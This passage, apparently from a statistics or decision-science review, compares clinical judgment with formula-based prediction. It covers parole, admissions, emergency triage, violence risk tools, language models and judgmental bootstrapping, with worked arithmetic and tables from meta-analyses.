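If the formula is right in a share h of the cases that the person reverses, each reversal changes the expected number of correct predictions by 1 − 2h. If both kinds of error are equally serious, reversals therefore help only when the formula is wrong in more than half of those cases.

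The person in this example showed some ability to spot the formula's mistakes but still made the result worse. The formula is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, so 100 random reversals would have caught about 20 errors and left about 740 correct predictions. The person caught 30. To break even, they would have had to find errors at two and a half times the rate expected by chance, or five times that rate if the formula were right in 90 per cent of cases.

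The threshold for a useful override changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a hospital considers sending home a patient with dangerous bleeding nine times as bad as admitting someone who did not need it. A doctor who overrides recommendations to discharge then does more good than harm if more than one in ten of the patients admitted this way are in danger. But the hospital could also apply the same weighting to the formula, by admitting everyone whose predicted risk exceeds one in ten. The doctor's overrides should be compared with that formula, because an improvement over the original one may only show that its cut-off was badly chosen.

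Grove and Meehl apply the same arithmetic to studies comparing clinicians with formulas. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are right equally often. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. In the studies they are not, so they tend to be wrong when they disagree.

Grove and Meehl go on to point out that this reasoning is valid for disagreements as a whole, but not for each type of disagreement. Most disagreements may have nothing to do with special facts. A clinician may weight the usual cues wrongly or inconsistently. Real broken-leg cases could be hidden among all these disagreements.

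In an invented example, the formula is again right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician disagrees with it in 200. In 20 of these, the clinician has noticed something decisive and is right 18 times. The other 180 disagreements arise because the clinician weights the information poorly or inconsistently, and the clinician is right in 72 of them. The clinician is therefore right in 90 of the disagreements and the formula in 110, which leaves the clinician with 780 correct predictions overall. A clinician who followed the formula except in the 20 special cases would make 816 correct predictions, more than either the clinician or the formula alone.

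The same figures show how a general warning against exceptions could backfire. If clinicians who work without a formula stopped acting on special facts but kept weighting the ordinary cues badly, their total would fall from 780 to 764. Grove and Meehl suggest that, if research confirmed this pattern, clinicians should learn that the equation usually does better and should set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study of the question.

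### Treating the judge's opinion as a cue

An override discards the formula's prediction. The college could instead add the officer's prediction to the equation as a fifth cue and use regression to estimate its weight.

We can use the lens model equation to work out how much this would help. As before, the outcome is O = F + u and the officer's prediction is J = M + v, where F and M are the predictions of the best linear formula and of the model of the judge. Since M uses only the four cues already in the regression, the regression can subtract M from J and use the remainder, v, which is uncorrelated with those cues.

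A predictor that is uncorrelated with the others adds the square of its own correlation with the outcome to R², the share of variance that the equation explains. Since v is uncorrelated with F, its covariance with O equals its covariance with u, which is C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)). Dividing by the standard deviation of v, which is √(1 − R_s²), gives a correlation of C·√(1 − R_e²). The best linear combination of the cues and the judge therefore has

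R² = R_e² + (1 − R_e²)·C²

The gain depends only on C and on how much the formula leaves unexplained. It does not depend on G or R_s, so in principle the officer need not weight the cues well or consistently. If R_e and R_s were 0.80 and C were 0.50, an officer with G = 0, whose usual weights are useless, would have an achievement of only 0.18. Adding this officer's predictions to the equation would still raise its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.854.

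A plain average, which gives the officer and the formula the same weight after putting both on the same scale, is less forgiving. Its correlation with the outcome is

(R_e + r_a) / √(2 + 2·G·R_s)

With G, R_e and R_s all at 0.80, the results are as follows.

| C | Judge alone | Formula alone | Plain average | Judge added as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.530 | 0.800 | 0.734 | 0.801 |
| 0.20 | 0.584 | 0.800 | 0.764 | 0.809 |
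| 0.38 | 0.649 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| 0.50 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.854 |

In every row, the judge is less accurate than the formula, but adding the judge's opinion with the right weight still improves the formula's predictions. At a C of 0.05, a typical value, the improvement is too small to matter. The plain average beats the formula only when C is above about 0.38. Below that, the judge still has useful information, but a college that gives the judge an equal say will make worse predictions than one that ignores the judge. If the judge has the final call and disregards the formula, accuracy falls further, to the figure for the judge alone.

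These figures assume that the college knows the right weights. A college that can't refit the equation, and can only choose how much weight to give its output and the officer's rating, gains less because it can't remove the effect of the officer's mistaken weights. At a C of 0.50, it would reach 0.834. The college also has to estimate C from past cases. If the true value is 0.05, it would need roughly 1,500 cases to distinguish the estimate from zero with the usual statistical test.

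Whether C is large enough to matter depends partly on what information the judge and the formula each have. Dawes and colleagues distinguish four cases: both have the same information, they have none in common, one has everything the other has and more, or they share some but each has some that the other lacks. If both have the same information, Recht's derivation implies that the judge could add nothing to the best formula, which need not be linear.

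Dawes and colleagues report that the part of a clinician's judgment that the linear model didn't capture was consistently unrelated to accuracy, even though clinicians usually had more information than the formula. They think this is why clinicians fail to improve a linear formula's output by adjusting it.

Dawes and colleagues discuss some medical exceptions. In a 1989 study of critically ill patients, a specialist who had examined each patient predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist might have noticed something at the bedside that the system didn't include. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did. Dawes and colleagues recommend entering even a clinician's overall impression of a patient into the equation to test whether it predicts anything. A judge's advantage from knowing more can be temporary,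 because people can add that knowledge to the next formula.

### Cases that a formula cannot tell apart

C shows only what a judge adds to a weighted sum of cues, but a hospital that uses machine learning needs to know what a doctor adds to a much more flexible model. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a method that works for any class of formulas.

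The simplest version uses the groups in Recht's derivation. If a doctor sees many pairs of patients with identical records and picks out the one in danger more often than chance would, the doctor must know something that the records do not contain.

Few patients have identical records, however, and no two X-rays are the same. Alur and colleagues therefore look for larger groups of practically equivalent cases. The analyst first chooses a class of feasible formulas, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. A group of cases is *indistinguishable* if, within it, every formula in the class has at most a negligible covariance with the outcome. The formulas may still separate one group from another very well. The analyst then checks whether the judge's predictions are related to the outcome within each group.

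If they are, the analyst fits a small regression in that group, which predicts the outcome from the judge's opinion alone. If they are not, the regression gives the judge's opinion a weight of zero and predicts the group's average. Alur and colleagues prove that within each group

error of this method + 4·Cov(y, J)² ≤ error of any formula in the class + 2α

Here the errors are average squared errors, and α is the largest covariance the analyst accepts as negligible. The factor of 4 appears because a prediction between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above one quarter.

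A judge can add real information to a formula without that information justifying an override. In an invented example, no available formula can tell 100 students apart, and 80 of them will pass. An admissions officer marks 20 as likely to fail. Of these, 12 pass, as do 68 of the other 80, so the pass rates are 60 per cent and 85 per cent. Using these two rates instead of 80 per cent for everyone reduces the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.15. But a college that rejected all 20 marked students would turn away 12 who would have passed to avoid 8 who would have failed.

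A further theorem turns the method into a test of whether the judge contributes something that no formula in the class can replace. If some set of yes-or-no formulas in the class could account for everything the judge's predictions reveal about the outcome, the covariance within each group could not exceed √(α/2). A larger covariance is therefore evidence of such a contribution. It does not show whether the judge has private information or uses the recorded data in a way too complex for the class to imitate. The bound is also loose, since it is 0.1 when α is 0.02, and the covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25.

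Alur and colleagues tried the method on diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung from X-rays. Physicians were not more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve the predictions for a subset of nearly 30 per cent of patients, which the method could identify in advance.

### A test in emergency medicine

A fuller medical example is acute bleeding in the digestive tract, where an emergency physician has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps with this decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine items, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has liver disease. Guidelines classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to discharge.

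Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 patients seen at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients had at least one of these outcomes.

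| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's decision | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of measure. The cut-off at 7 gives far more correct decisions than the physicians did, but it would also send home 27 per cent of the patients who had a bad outcome, which no hospital would accept. The physicians correctly discharged slightly more of the other patients than a cut-off that misses equally few bad outcomes would.

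Alur and colleagues then asked whether the physicians knew anything that the score missed. They first divided 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups whose members were identical on all nine items. On average, the physicians' decisions still helped predict bad outcomes within these groups, but most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show for which kinds of patient this was true. Grouping patients by total score produced larger groups, and the physicians' decisions predicted outcomes at most scores. That result left open whether a better formula could have extracted the same information from the nine items.

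The main test used all decision trees with up to three levels, which could use the score as well as the nine items. This produced seven groups. Among the 724 patients set aside, the physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups, most clearly in one mid-risk group. So the physicians had some information that none of these trees could provide.

Adding the physicians' decisions reduced the average squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. With only 724 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that physicians' opinions greatly improve predictions for patients in general.

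The relation within groups could also arise because admission makes an urgent procedure more likely, in which case the physician's decision would partly cause the outcome it supposedly predicted. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small, because a specialist usually decides about the procedure and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. Their argument reduces the concern but does not remove it, since a patient has to be in hospital for the specialist to operate. The test also covers only the nine items and the score, so a formula with access to the patient's full history might have captured some of what the physicians knew.

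Finally, they used the seven groups to divide the work. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy automatically admitted the group with a predicted risk of at least 90 per cent and left everyone else to the physicians. It automated 7.6 per cent of decisions and changed none of the results, because the physicians had admitted all of these patients. It could still prevent a future patient in this group from being sent home by mistake.

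Another policy consulted the physicians only for the group in which their judgment added most, and automated 86 per cent of decisions. Among patients who had no bad outcome, it cut unnecessary admissions from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent. But among those who did have one, it admitted only 97.4 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent under the physicians and the guidelines' minimum of 99 per cent. Alur and colleagues therefore caution that it may be unsuitable for real use. The results may also somewhat overstate its performance, because they chose it by comparing all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients.

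## Head-to-head comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction

Recht's derivation does not show whether the formula that a prison or college actually uses predicts better than its judges. To find out, researchers have a judge and a formula each make a prediction for the same cases, then score both against the same later outcome. Some studies use old files and hide the recorded outcome from the judge.

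Scores can be misleading even when both methods judge the same cases. A judge who is allowed to skip hard cases will look better than one who must judge every case, and a formula's error rates depend on the cut-off at which it starts to predict failure. Both problems arise in the earliest comparison that Meehl found.

### Parole in Illinois

In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would violate parole. According to Recht, he advocated a more liberal parole system and thought a score could be fairer and less political than the existing procedure. Burgess collected the records of 1,000 men paroled from three state prisons and listed 21 factors, including the type of offence, the length of the sentence, the man's age and his father's nationality. A man's score was the number of factors on which he belonged to a group with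 a lower violation rate than the parolees as a whole, so every factor counted equally.

Only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored fewer than five.

Two prison psychiatrists also classified the men as likely to succeed, likely to fail or doubtful. The table shows how often each prediction was right. Meehl's figures for the score, given in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, differ from Recht's.

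| Method | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, Meehl's figures | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's score, Recht's figures (success means at least ten points) | 86% | 51% |

Both sets of figures could come from the same scores with different cut-offs. Raising the cut-off makes predictions of success more reliable and predictions of failure less so. If 28 per cent of the men violated parole, a cut-off that predicts failure for about 9 per cent of all the men would fit Meehl's figures, and one that predicts failure for about 38 per cent would fit Recht's.

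Meehl concluded that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and clearly worse at predicting failure. On Recht's figures, which use a different cut-off, the score predicts both at least as well as either psychiatrist, so the psychiatrists' small advantage depends on the cut-off. The score also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a man doubtful, and Burgess did not report how often they did so.

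The score was still not very accurate overall. If 28 per cent of the men violated parole, somebody who predicted success for every man would have been right 72 per cent of the time. The score would have been right about 75 per cent of the time on Meehl's figures and about 73 per cent on Recht's. It was more useful for finding small groups with a very high or very low risk.

Burgess tested the score on the same men whose records he had used to decide which groups earned points. Chance patterns in those records probably inflated its measured accuracy very little, because there were 1,000 men and the score weighted every factor equally.

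### From Meehl's review to later comparisons

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 relevant comparisons, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

One of the ties came from Harvard, where in 1936 Henry Chauncey compared predictions of first-year grades for 100 randomly chosen freshmen. The formula used high-school rank and College Board examination scores. Three members of the freshman dean's office predicted grades from the same two cues plus letters of recommendation, a list of activities and the student's reasons for coming to Harvard. All four sets of predictions had correlations with grades in the 0.60s, and the formula came second. With 100 students, a correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the order could easily have been different in another sample. A tie still matters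 to a college, because a clerk can apply the formula without reading the letters.

Nearly all of Meehl's studies were about predicting success in school or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a severe mental illness. Later studies covered a wider range, and Dawes and colleagues list ten areas, including heart attacks, bankruptcy and the dismissal of police officers. In a 1976 study, loan officers received financial information about 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 per cent of the time, which was well above the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing but below the 82 per cent achieved with a statistical method.

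A formula can also predict better than people when neither predicts well. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers, whose recommendations the board almost always followed, rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. Researchers followed the released prisoners for a year, during which about a quarter failed on parole. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any measure of failure. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which explains only about 5 per cent of the variation. The interviewers were better at predicting how serious new crimes would be, with a correlation of 0.27, but the single fact of whether the prisoner had ever used heroin had a correlation of 0.45.

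### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, chosen by fixed rules. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons on human health and behaviour. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) concentrated on mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies in 56 years of research and calculated 92 effect sizes, 48 of which they used in their strictest analysis. The table combines the average gains with the splits Recht reports.

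| Meta-analysis | Average gain from the formula | Formula better | About equal | Judge better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | about 10% | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Aegisdottir and colleagues, 48 effect sizes | 13% | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The formula is rarely less accurate than the clinician, but often it is not much more accurate. In the first row, Recht counts the two methods as roughly equal if they were within about five percentage points of each other. A different margin would change the split, and Grove and colleagues' own estimates of the share of studies in which the formula did substantially better range from 33 to 47 per cent, depending on the analysis.

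The average gains are also modest in absolute terms. If a judge is right in 60 cases out of 100, a relative gain of 10 per cent adds six correct predictions. This could matter a great deal to a prison system making thousands of decisions, but a single clinician would struggle to notice it. The gain in a particular clinic may also differ from the average. Aegisdottir and colleagues found that accuracy varied with what people were predicting, where the data came from, the type of formula and how much information each side had.

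The largest reported advantage for mechanical prediction comes from hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Each study had to compare clinical and mechanical predictions of the same criterion, such as supervisors' ratings, promotion or college grades. The formula could not use information that the judges lacked. When a study tested several sets of cues, Kuncel and colleagues chose the comparison in which the formula and the judges had the most similar information, though they allowed the judges some extra.

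For job performance, the formula's correlation was more than 50 per cent higher than the judges'. This gain looks much larger than those in the other two meta-analyses partly because of the choice of measure. Suppose that the judges' predictions correlate 0.30 with job performance and the formula's correlate 0.45. If both predictions and performance follow bell curves, about 60 of every 100 people whom the judges place in the upper half will perform in the upper half. With the formula, the number rises to about 65.

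Kuncel and colleagues think they may have underestimated the difference. Employers can observe the job performance only of people they hire, which usually makes correlations smaller, and supervisors' ratings measure performance imperfectly. In one of their examples, correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with an unreliable rating would become 0.32 and 0.39 if the rating were perfectly reliable. They lacked the data to make such corrections.

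### Interviews and extra information

Interviewing somebody often doesn't improve a judge's predictions, even though it provides information that a formula based on records lacks. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. In Dawes's study of graduate admissions, even a single cue such as the applicant's grade average predicted success better than a committee that had the whole file.

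In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians did not outperform the formula even when they had more information, and that the extra information often did not narrow the gap. Manski and Sheshinski (2023) quote this conclusion in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* and say that later research has largely supported it, with occasional caveats.

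Extra information can make predictions less accurate because the judge has to combine it with everything else. Kuncel and colleagues blame excessive attention to conspicuous cues and inconsistent weighting. An admissions officer who has just had a lively conversation with an applicant may give the conversation more weight than four years of grades, and may do this for one applicant but not for the next. The conversation helps only if what the officer learns improves accuracy more than these weighting errors reduce it.

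Some of the exceptions come from medicine. Besides the specialist who outperformed APACHE-II, Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' rule. In both studies, the doctors may have done better only because they had information that the formulas lacked.

### Were the judges and the tests fair?

Meehl acknowledged that some of the judges might have been poor representatives of their profession. He complained that almost all that readers could learn about the judge in one study was that he was a Bavarian physician. Only five of the studies he reviewed gave separate results for individual clinicians, so the averages in the other studies could have hidden a few very good ones.

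The available results offer little support for the hope that especially skilled or experienced judges can beat the formula. In the study of fourteen counsellors who predicted freshmen's grades, eleven were less accurate than the regression equation. The other three were more accurate, but not significantly so. Even among similar judges, some will come out ahead by luck, so Meehl wanted studies that followed the same clinicians over time to see whether the best ones stayed the best. Grove and colleagues found that the formula's advantage did not depend on the judges' experience. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas had a similar advantage over experts who knew the jobs and organisations well.

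Lack of motivation is also a poor general explanation. The Pennsylvania interviewers had strong reason to take the task seriously, because their recommendations determined whether people left prison. However, they may have received little feedback about their mistakes.

Another objection is that researchers sometimes tested a formula on the data they had used to build it. Meehl accepted this criticism of some early studies. But in eight of the fifteen studies that combined several cues, the researchers had chosen the weights by judgment or another method that did not optimize the fit, which put those formulas at a disadvantage.

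Later researchers could also estimate how much a formula owed to chance. One common correction, which Dawes and colleagues describe, is

corrected R² = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

Here k is the number of cues and n is the number of cases. The Pennsylvania formula had three cues, and the board released about 629 prisoners. The correction reduces the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.21, so chance fitting cannot explain much of the difference between the formula and the interviewers. Kuncel and colleagues used a related correction and excluded results from formulas built by first searching the data for the most successful cues.

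### Outcomes that suit formulas

Researchers need outcomes that they can count, such as grades, arrests and bankruptcies. A psychologist might care more about whether a patient comes to understand a troubled marriage, and it is reasonable to object that the comparisons provide little evidence about such goals. Dismissing them because they favour formulas is less reasonable, since clinicians and admissions officers regularly claim to predict the countable outcomes too. One of the criteria in the hiring studies was supervisors' ratings, which the formula predicted better than human judges did, even though such ratings are themselves human judgments and might be expected to favour human judges.

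Acting on predictions can cause a more serious problem. If nurses watch a patient closely because a clinician expects violence, the patient may have no opportunity to become violent, and the correct warning then looks like a mistake. Dawes and colleagues discuss this as an explanation for the results of a study of psychiatric wards. They also consider whether the Pennsylvania interviewers were good at identifying prisoners who should stay in prison, since the follow-up could not show what those prisoners would have done outside.

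They reply that critics need a new explanation for every study, while the same result keeps appearing in very different fields. That is a good answer to someone who rejects the whole literature, but it does not remove the problem from an individual comparison. Prison officials comparing their interviewers' predictions with a formula's still have to account for the people who were never released.

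### Accurate predictions and good decisions

The economists Manski and Sheshinski have a different objection. They accept that the psychological research gives reason to doubt clinicians' predictions, but they deny that this justifies requiring doctors to follow formula-based guidelines. A good medical decision also depends on what each possible result would mean for the patient.

Their example is a choice between routine surveillance and more aggressive care for women at risk of breast cancer. Let B be the benefit of aggressive care to a woman who would develop the disease, and let L be the loss that it causes to a woman who would not. Aggressive care is the better choice when the probability of disease is above

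p* = L / (L + B)

One American guideline sets the threshold at a 1.7 per cent risk of invasive cancer over five years. In this equation, that threshold implies that B is about 58 times L. A woman who dreads the side effects of aggressive care might reasonably want a higher threshold.

An inaccurate prediction can still lead to the right decision. If a woman's true risk is 3 per cent and her doctor estimates 6 per cent, the doctor chooses correctly because both figures are above the threshold. If the true risk is 1.8 per cent and the doctor estimates 1.6 per cent, the estimate is much closer but falls on the wrong side of the threshold, so the doctor makes the wrong choice. This mistake does little harm, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold.

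Manski and Sheshinski also point out that most studies tested yes-or-no predictions. A doctor may answer "yes" whether they think a disease is 51 per cent or 99 per cent likely, so we can learn very little from the answer about how accurate the doctor's probabilities are. Patients need accurate probabilities when the threshold for a decision is far from 50 per cent.

Doctors may know things that the guideline's formula leaves out. The formula for breast cancer, for example, counts close relatives who had the disease but ignores how old they were when they developed it. Suppose 100 women have the same recorded data and routine surveillance is better for 90 of them. For the other ten, facts known only to the doctor make aggressive care better. A guideline that recommends surveillance for everyone leads to ten mistakes. If all mistakes are equally harmful, doctors who decide for themselves do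 better only if they choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. If mistakes about the ten women are four times as harmful, the required figure falls to about 69 per cent.

The comparisons reviewed so far do not supply this percentage. They support using a formula to estimate the risk, but not requiring the same treatment for every woman above a certain risk. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) similarly concludes that the better method of diagnosis depends on the benefits of correct diagnoses and the harms of false alarms. It attributes differences between doctors and rules mainly to the thresholds at which they diagnose a disease.

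### Structured professional judgment

Forensic psychologists, who assess people for courts and prisons, have developed a compromise called structured professional judgment. An actuarial tool for predicting violence, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, adds up scores for fixed risk factors and converts the total into a probability. A structured tool, such as the HCR-20, also lists risk factors supported by research, but the evaluator decides how relevant each one is to the person and then judges the overall risk, so this is still clinical prediction.

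The compromise appears to work much better than unaided judgment. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a summary for practitioners, reports that Aegisdottir and colleagues found statistical methods to be 17 per cent more accurate than clinical judgment at predicting violence or crime. Structured judgment has largely closed that gap. Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found it comparable in accuracy to actuarial tools, particularly when researchers used the evaluators' overall ratings instead of adding up the items.

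That last detail counts against the view that people always predict worse when they combine good information themselves. One possible explanation is that the fixed list prevents evaluators from relying on irrelevant cues. Another is that the evaluators were compared with a simple total, which is a weaker standard than the best possible formula.

Two later reviews also found that no approach was clearly better. Singh, Grann and Fazel covered 68 studies and 25,980 people in 2011, and Fazel and colleagues covered 73 samples and 24,827 people in 2012. In the second review, only 41 per cent of those whom violence tools classified as high risk later committed a violent offence, while 91 per cent of those classified as low risk did not. A high figure for the low-risk group is easier to achieve when most people never become violent.

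These results are weaker evidence of equality than a direct comparison would be. The reviews pooled studies of different tools in different populations, and that variation could hide a real difference between two methods. Singh and colleagues also found that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity of independent studies. This discrepancy affects both actuarial and structured tools.

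The most recent meta-analysis that Palo Alto University describes, a preregistered 2025 study by Viljoen and colleagues, compared risk assessment tools directly with unstructured judgment and found that the tools predicted better. This strengthens the case for giving evaluators some structure, but it does not settle whether an evaluator who already uses a good list of factors should also leave the final judgment to a formula.

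### Is a language model a clinician or a formula?

All three meta-analyses of clinical and mechanical prediction appeared before language models came into wide use. The formulas they reviewed needed numbers or categories, so somebody first had to turn an interview or a letter into a rating. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl still considered computers barely able to recognise printed characters. Language models can now process the written notes in electronic health records, so a formula could use far more information.

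A prediction made with a language model can be clinical or mechanical, depending on how people use the model. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will have to return within a month. It could use a language model to check whether each patient's notes mention a previous fall, and then enter the answer into a regression equation. The prediction would be mechanical because the language model would only collect a cue, as the pathologists did when they rated biopsy slides.

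The hospital could also train a language model on the notes of thousands of earlier patients and on records of who came back. If it used the model's probability without changes, the prediction would also be actuarial, even though nobody could read the rule off a card. Recht's description of modern AI as a form of statistical prediction fits this case well.

The statistical category fits less well when a doctor pastes the notes into a general-purpose chatbot and asks how likely the patient is to return. Aegisdottir and colleagues describe the statistical method as well specified and potentially completely reproducible. If the hospital fixed the chatbot's version, the wording of the question and every setting that introduces randomness, the chatbot might be mechanical in the narrow sense that the same input always produced the same output. But nobody would have specified how much each fact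 should count, or fitted the answers to the outcomes of similar patients. In these respects the chatbot is closer to a judge than to Meehl's actuary, and the record of regression equations is no evidence that it will outperform a doctor.

A head-to-head comparison can test this, but the language model's training text may have included reports of the same cases and their outcomes. Testing the model on those cases would be like testing an equation on the data used to build it. Using cases whose outcomes became known only after training avoids this problem. The researchers also need to consider who wrote the notes. A doctor who records that a patient seemed confused has already picked out an important fact, so the accuracy of a language model's predictions from those notes depends partly on the doctor's skill.

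The comparison should also include a simple formula. Suppose the doctors are right in 70 per cent of cases, the chatbot in 75 per cent and a short point score in 78 per cent. A study that left out the point score would make the chatbot look like the best choice, although the score is more accurate and fits on an index card.

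## Models fitted to a judge's own decisions

Fitting a statistical formula to outcomes requires records that don't always exist, such as student results for a college's new degree course or loan repayments in a country a bank has just entered. The college or bank may still employ people with relevant experience, and judgmental bootstrapping turns their judgments into a formula.

### How to build a model of the judge

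The college fits its equation to the officer's predictions for a set of files and then applies the equation to new applicants, though somebody still has to rate the interviews and letters. The files should resemble those the college expects to receive, since the officer may weight the cues differently for strong applicants than for weak ones.

The college doesn't need many files to fit the model. In the worked example for the lens model equation, the officer had an achievement of 0.53, and a model with exactly the officer's usual weights reached 0.64. A regression only estimates those weights. If the cues follow bell curves, a model built from 40 files with four cues would reach about 0.62 on new applicants. With ten cues and only 30 files, it would reach about 0.56, because noise in the officer's judgments would distort the estimated weights much more.

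Testing the model on new cases is still good practice, but it matters less than it does for an ordinary formula. The weights are chosen without using the outcomes, so chance patterns in the outcomes can have little effect on them.

### The first studies

*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Yntema and Torgerson on cooperation between people and computers. In that experiment, people estimated the "worth" of ellipses that differed in size, elongation and greyness, and learned the right answer after each estimate. The experimenters calculated the true worth by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products. An equation fitted to people's estimates that only weighted and added the properties therefore had the wrong form, but it still predicted the true worth better than the people did.

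The wrong form reduces accuracy only slightly here because worth always rises with each property. If each property takes the values 1 to 6 equally often and independently of the others, the best weighted sum still has a correlation of 0.97 with worth.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus model of man*, applied the method to clinical psychology. His 29 clinicians read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that gives eleven scores, and placed each patient on a scale from neurotic to psychotic. He measured accuracy against the diagnosis each patient's hospital had made with fuller information. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. He reports that these models were generally more accurate than the clinicians, even when he built them on a small set of cases and compared them with the clinicians on a new set.

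In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Dawes tried the method on his own department's admissions committee. He fitted an equation to the committee's ratings of applicants, and later compared both with the faculty's opinions of 111 enrolled students. Around the same time, Wiggins and Kohen asked 98 psychology graduate students to predict other students' first-year grades from ten cues.

The table gives these studies' correlations with the criterion, as collected in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979). Figures for studies with several judges are averages.

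| Study | Prediction | Judge | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yntema and Torgerson | Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Goldberg | Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Dawes | Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Wiggins and Kohen | First-year graduate grades | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The model is more accurate than the judges in every row, but in Goldberg's study only by 0.03. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Dividing the model's 0.31 by 0.46 gives a matching (G) of about 0.67. The clinicians therefore lost far more accuracy by weighting the scores wrongly than by applying their weights inconsistently, and bootstrapping corrects only the inconsistency.

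Meehl had expected regression to beat a beginner at this task but not a skilled clinician, who would read the eleven scores as a pattern. He was partly right. The residuals from the linear models of the clinicians' judgments were correlated with the residuals from the linear model of the diagnoses, so the clinicians were using some valid rule that a weighted sum could not express. Their models were still more accurate than they were, because the models left out the clinicians' noise as well as the rule, and the noise reduced accuracy more than the rule increased it.

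Dawes's result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 111 students, the difference between 0.19 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Also, the faculty could rate only students whom the committee had admitted. This narrows the range of the committee's ratings more than the range of the model's predictions, so it lowers the committee's correlation more. For example, suppose both have a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, the model has an R_s of 0.80, and the variance of the committee's ratings among admitted students is 30 per cent of the variance among all applicants. Among the admitted students, the model's correlation would then be 0.25 and the committee's 0.23, which would account for a third of the gap Dawes found.

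Even single cues had predicted better than the committee, so Dawes inferred that its attempts to assess other important qualities had made its judgment less valid. He thought the committee had only a vague idea of what those qualities were and no way of assessing them.

According to Hardy and colleagues, by 1979 Dawes was calling the success of bootstrapping "pervasive" and could cite only one exception, Robert Libby's 1976 bankruptcy study. The 43 loan officers in that study tended to predict better than their models. Goldberg replied that a few extreme financial ratios had distorted the equations, and that the models did slightly better than the officers once he had transformed the ratios. The dispute shows that a model can predict worse than the judge because of how its equation is specified, even if the judge has no special insight.

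### How large the gain is on average

Karelaia and Hogarth provide the broadest test. The figures here come from their 2007 working paper, which covers 259 tasks from 78 papers. In an average task, 19 judges made 88 predictions each. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 articles, so its averages may differ slightly.

Mean achievement was 0.55. The average G was 0.81, R_e was 0.79, R_s was 0.80 and C was 0.05. The model of the judge had a mean accuracy of 0.64, about 0.09 higher than the judges' own achievement. The table shows how this gain varied. Some papers lacked some figures, so the gain does not always exactly equal the difference between the other two columns.

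| Tasks | Judge | Model of the judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Judges with some training | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Laboratory | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Field | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Researcher gave the cue values | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
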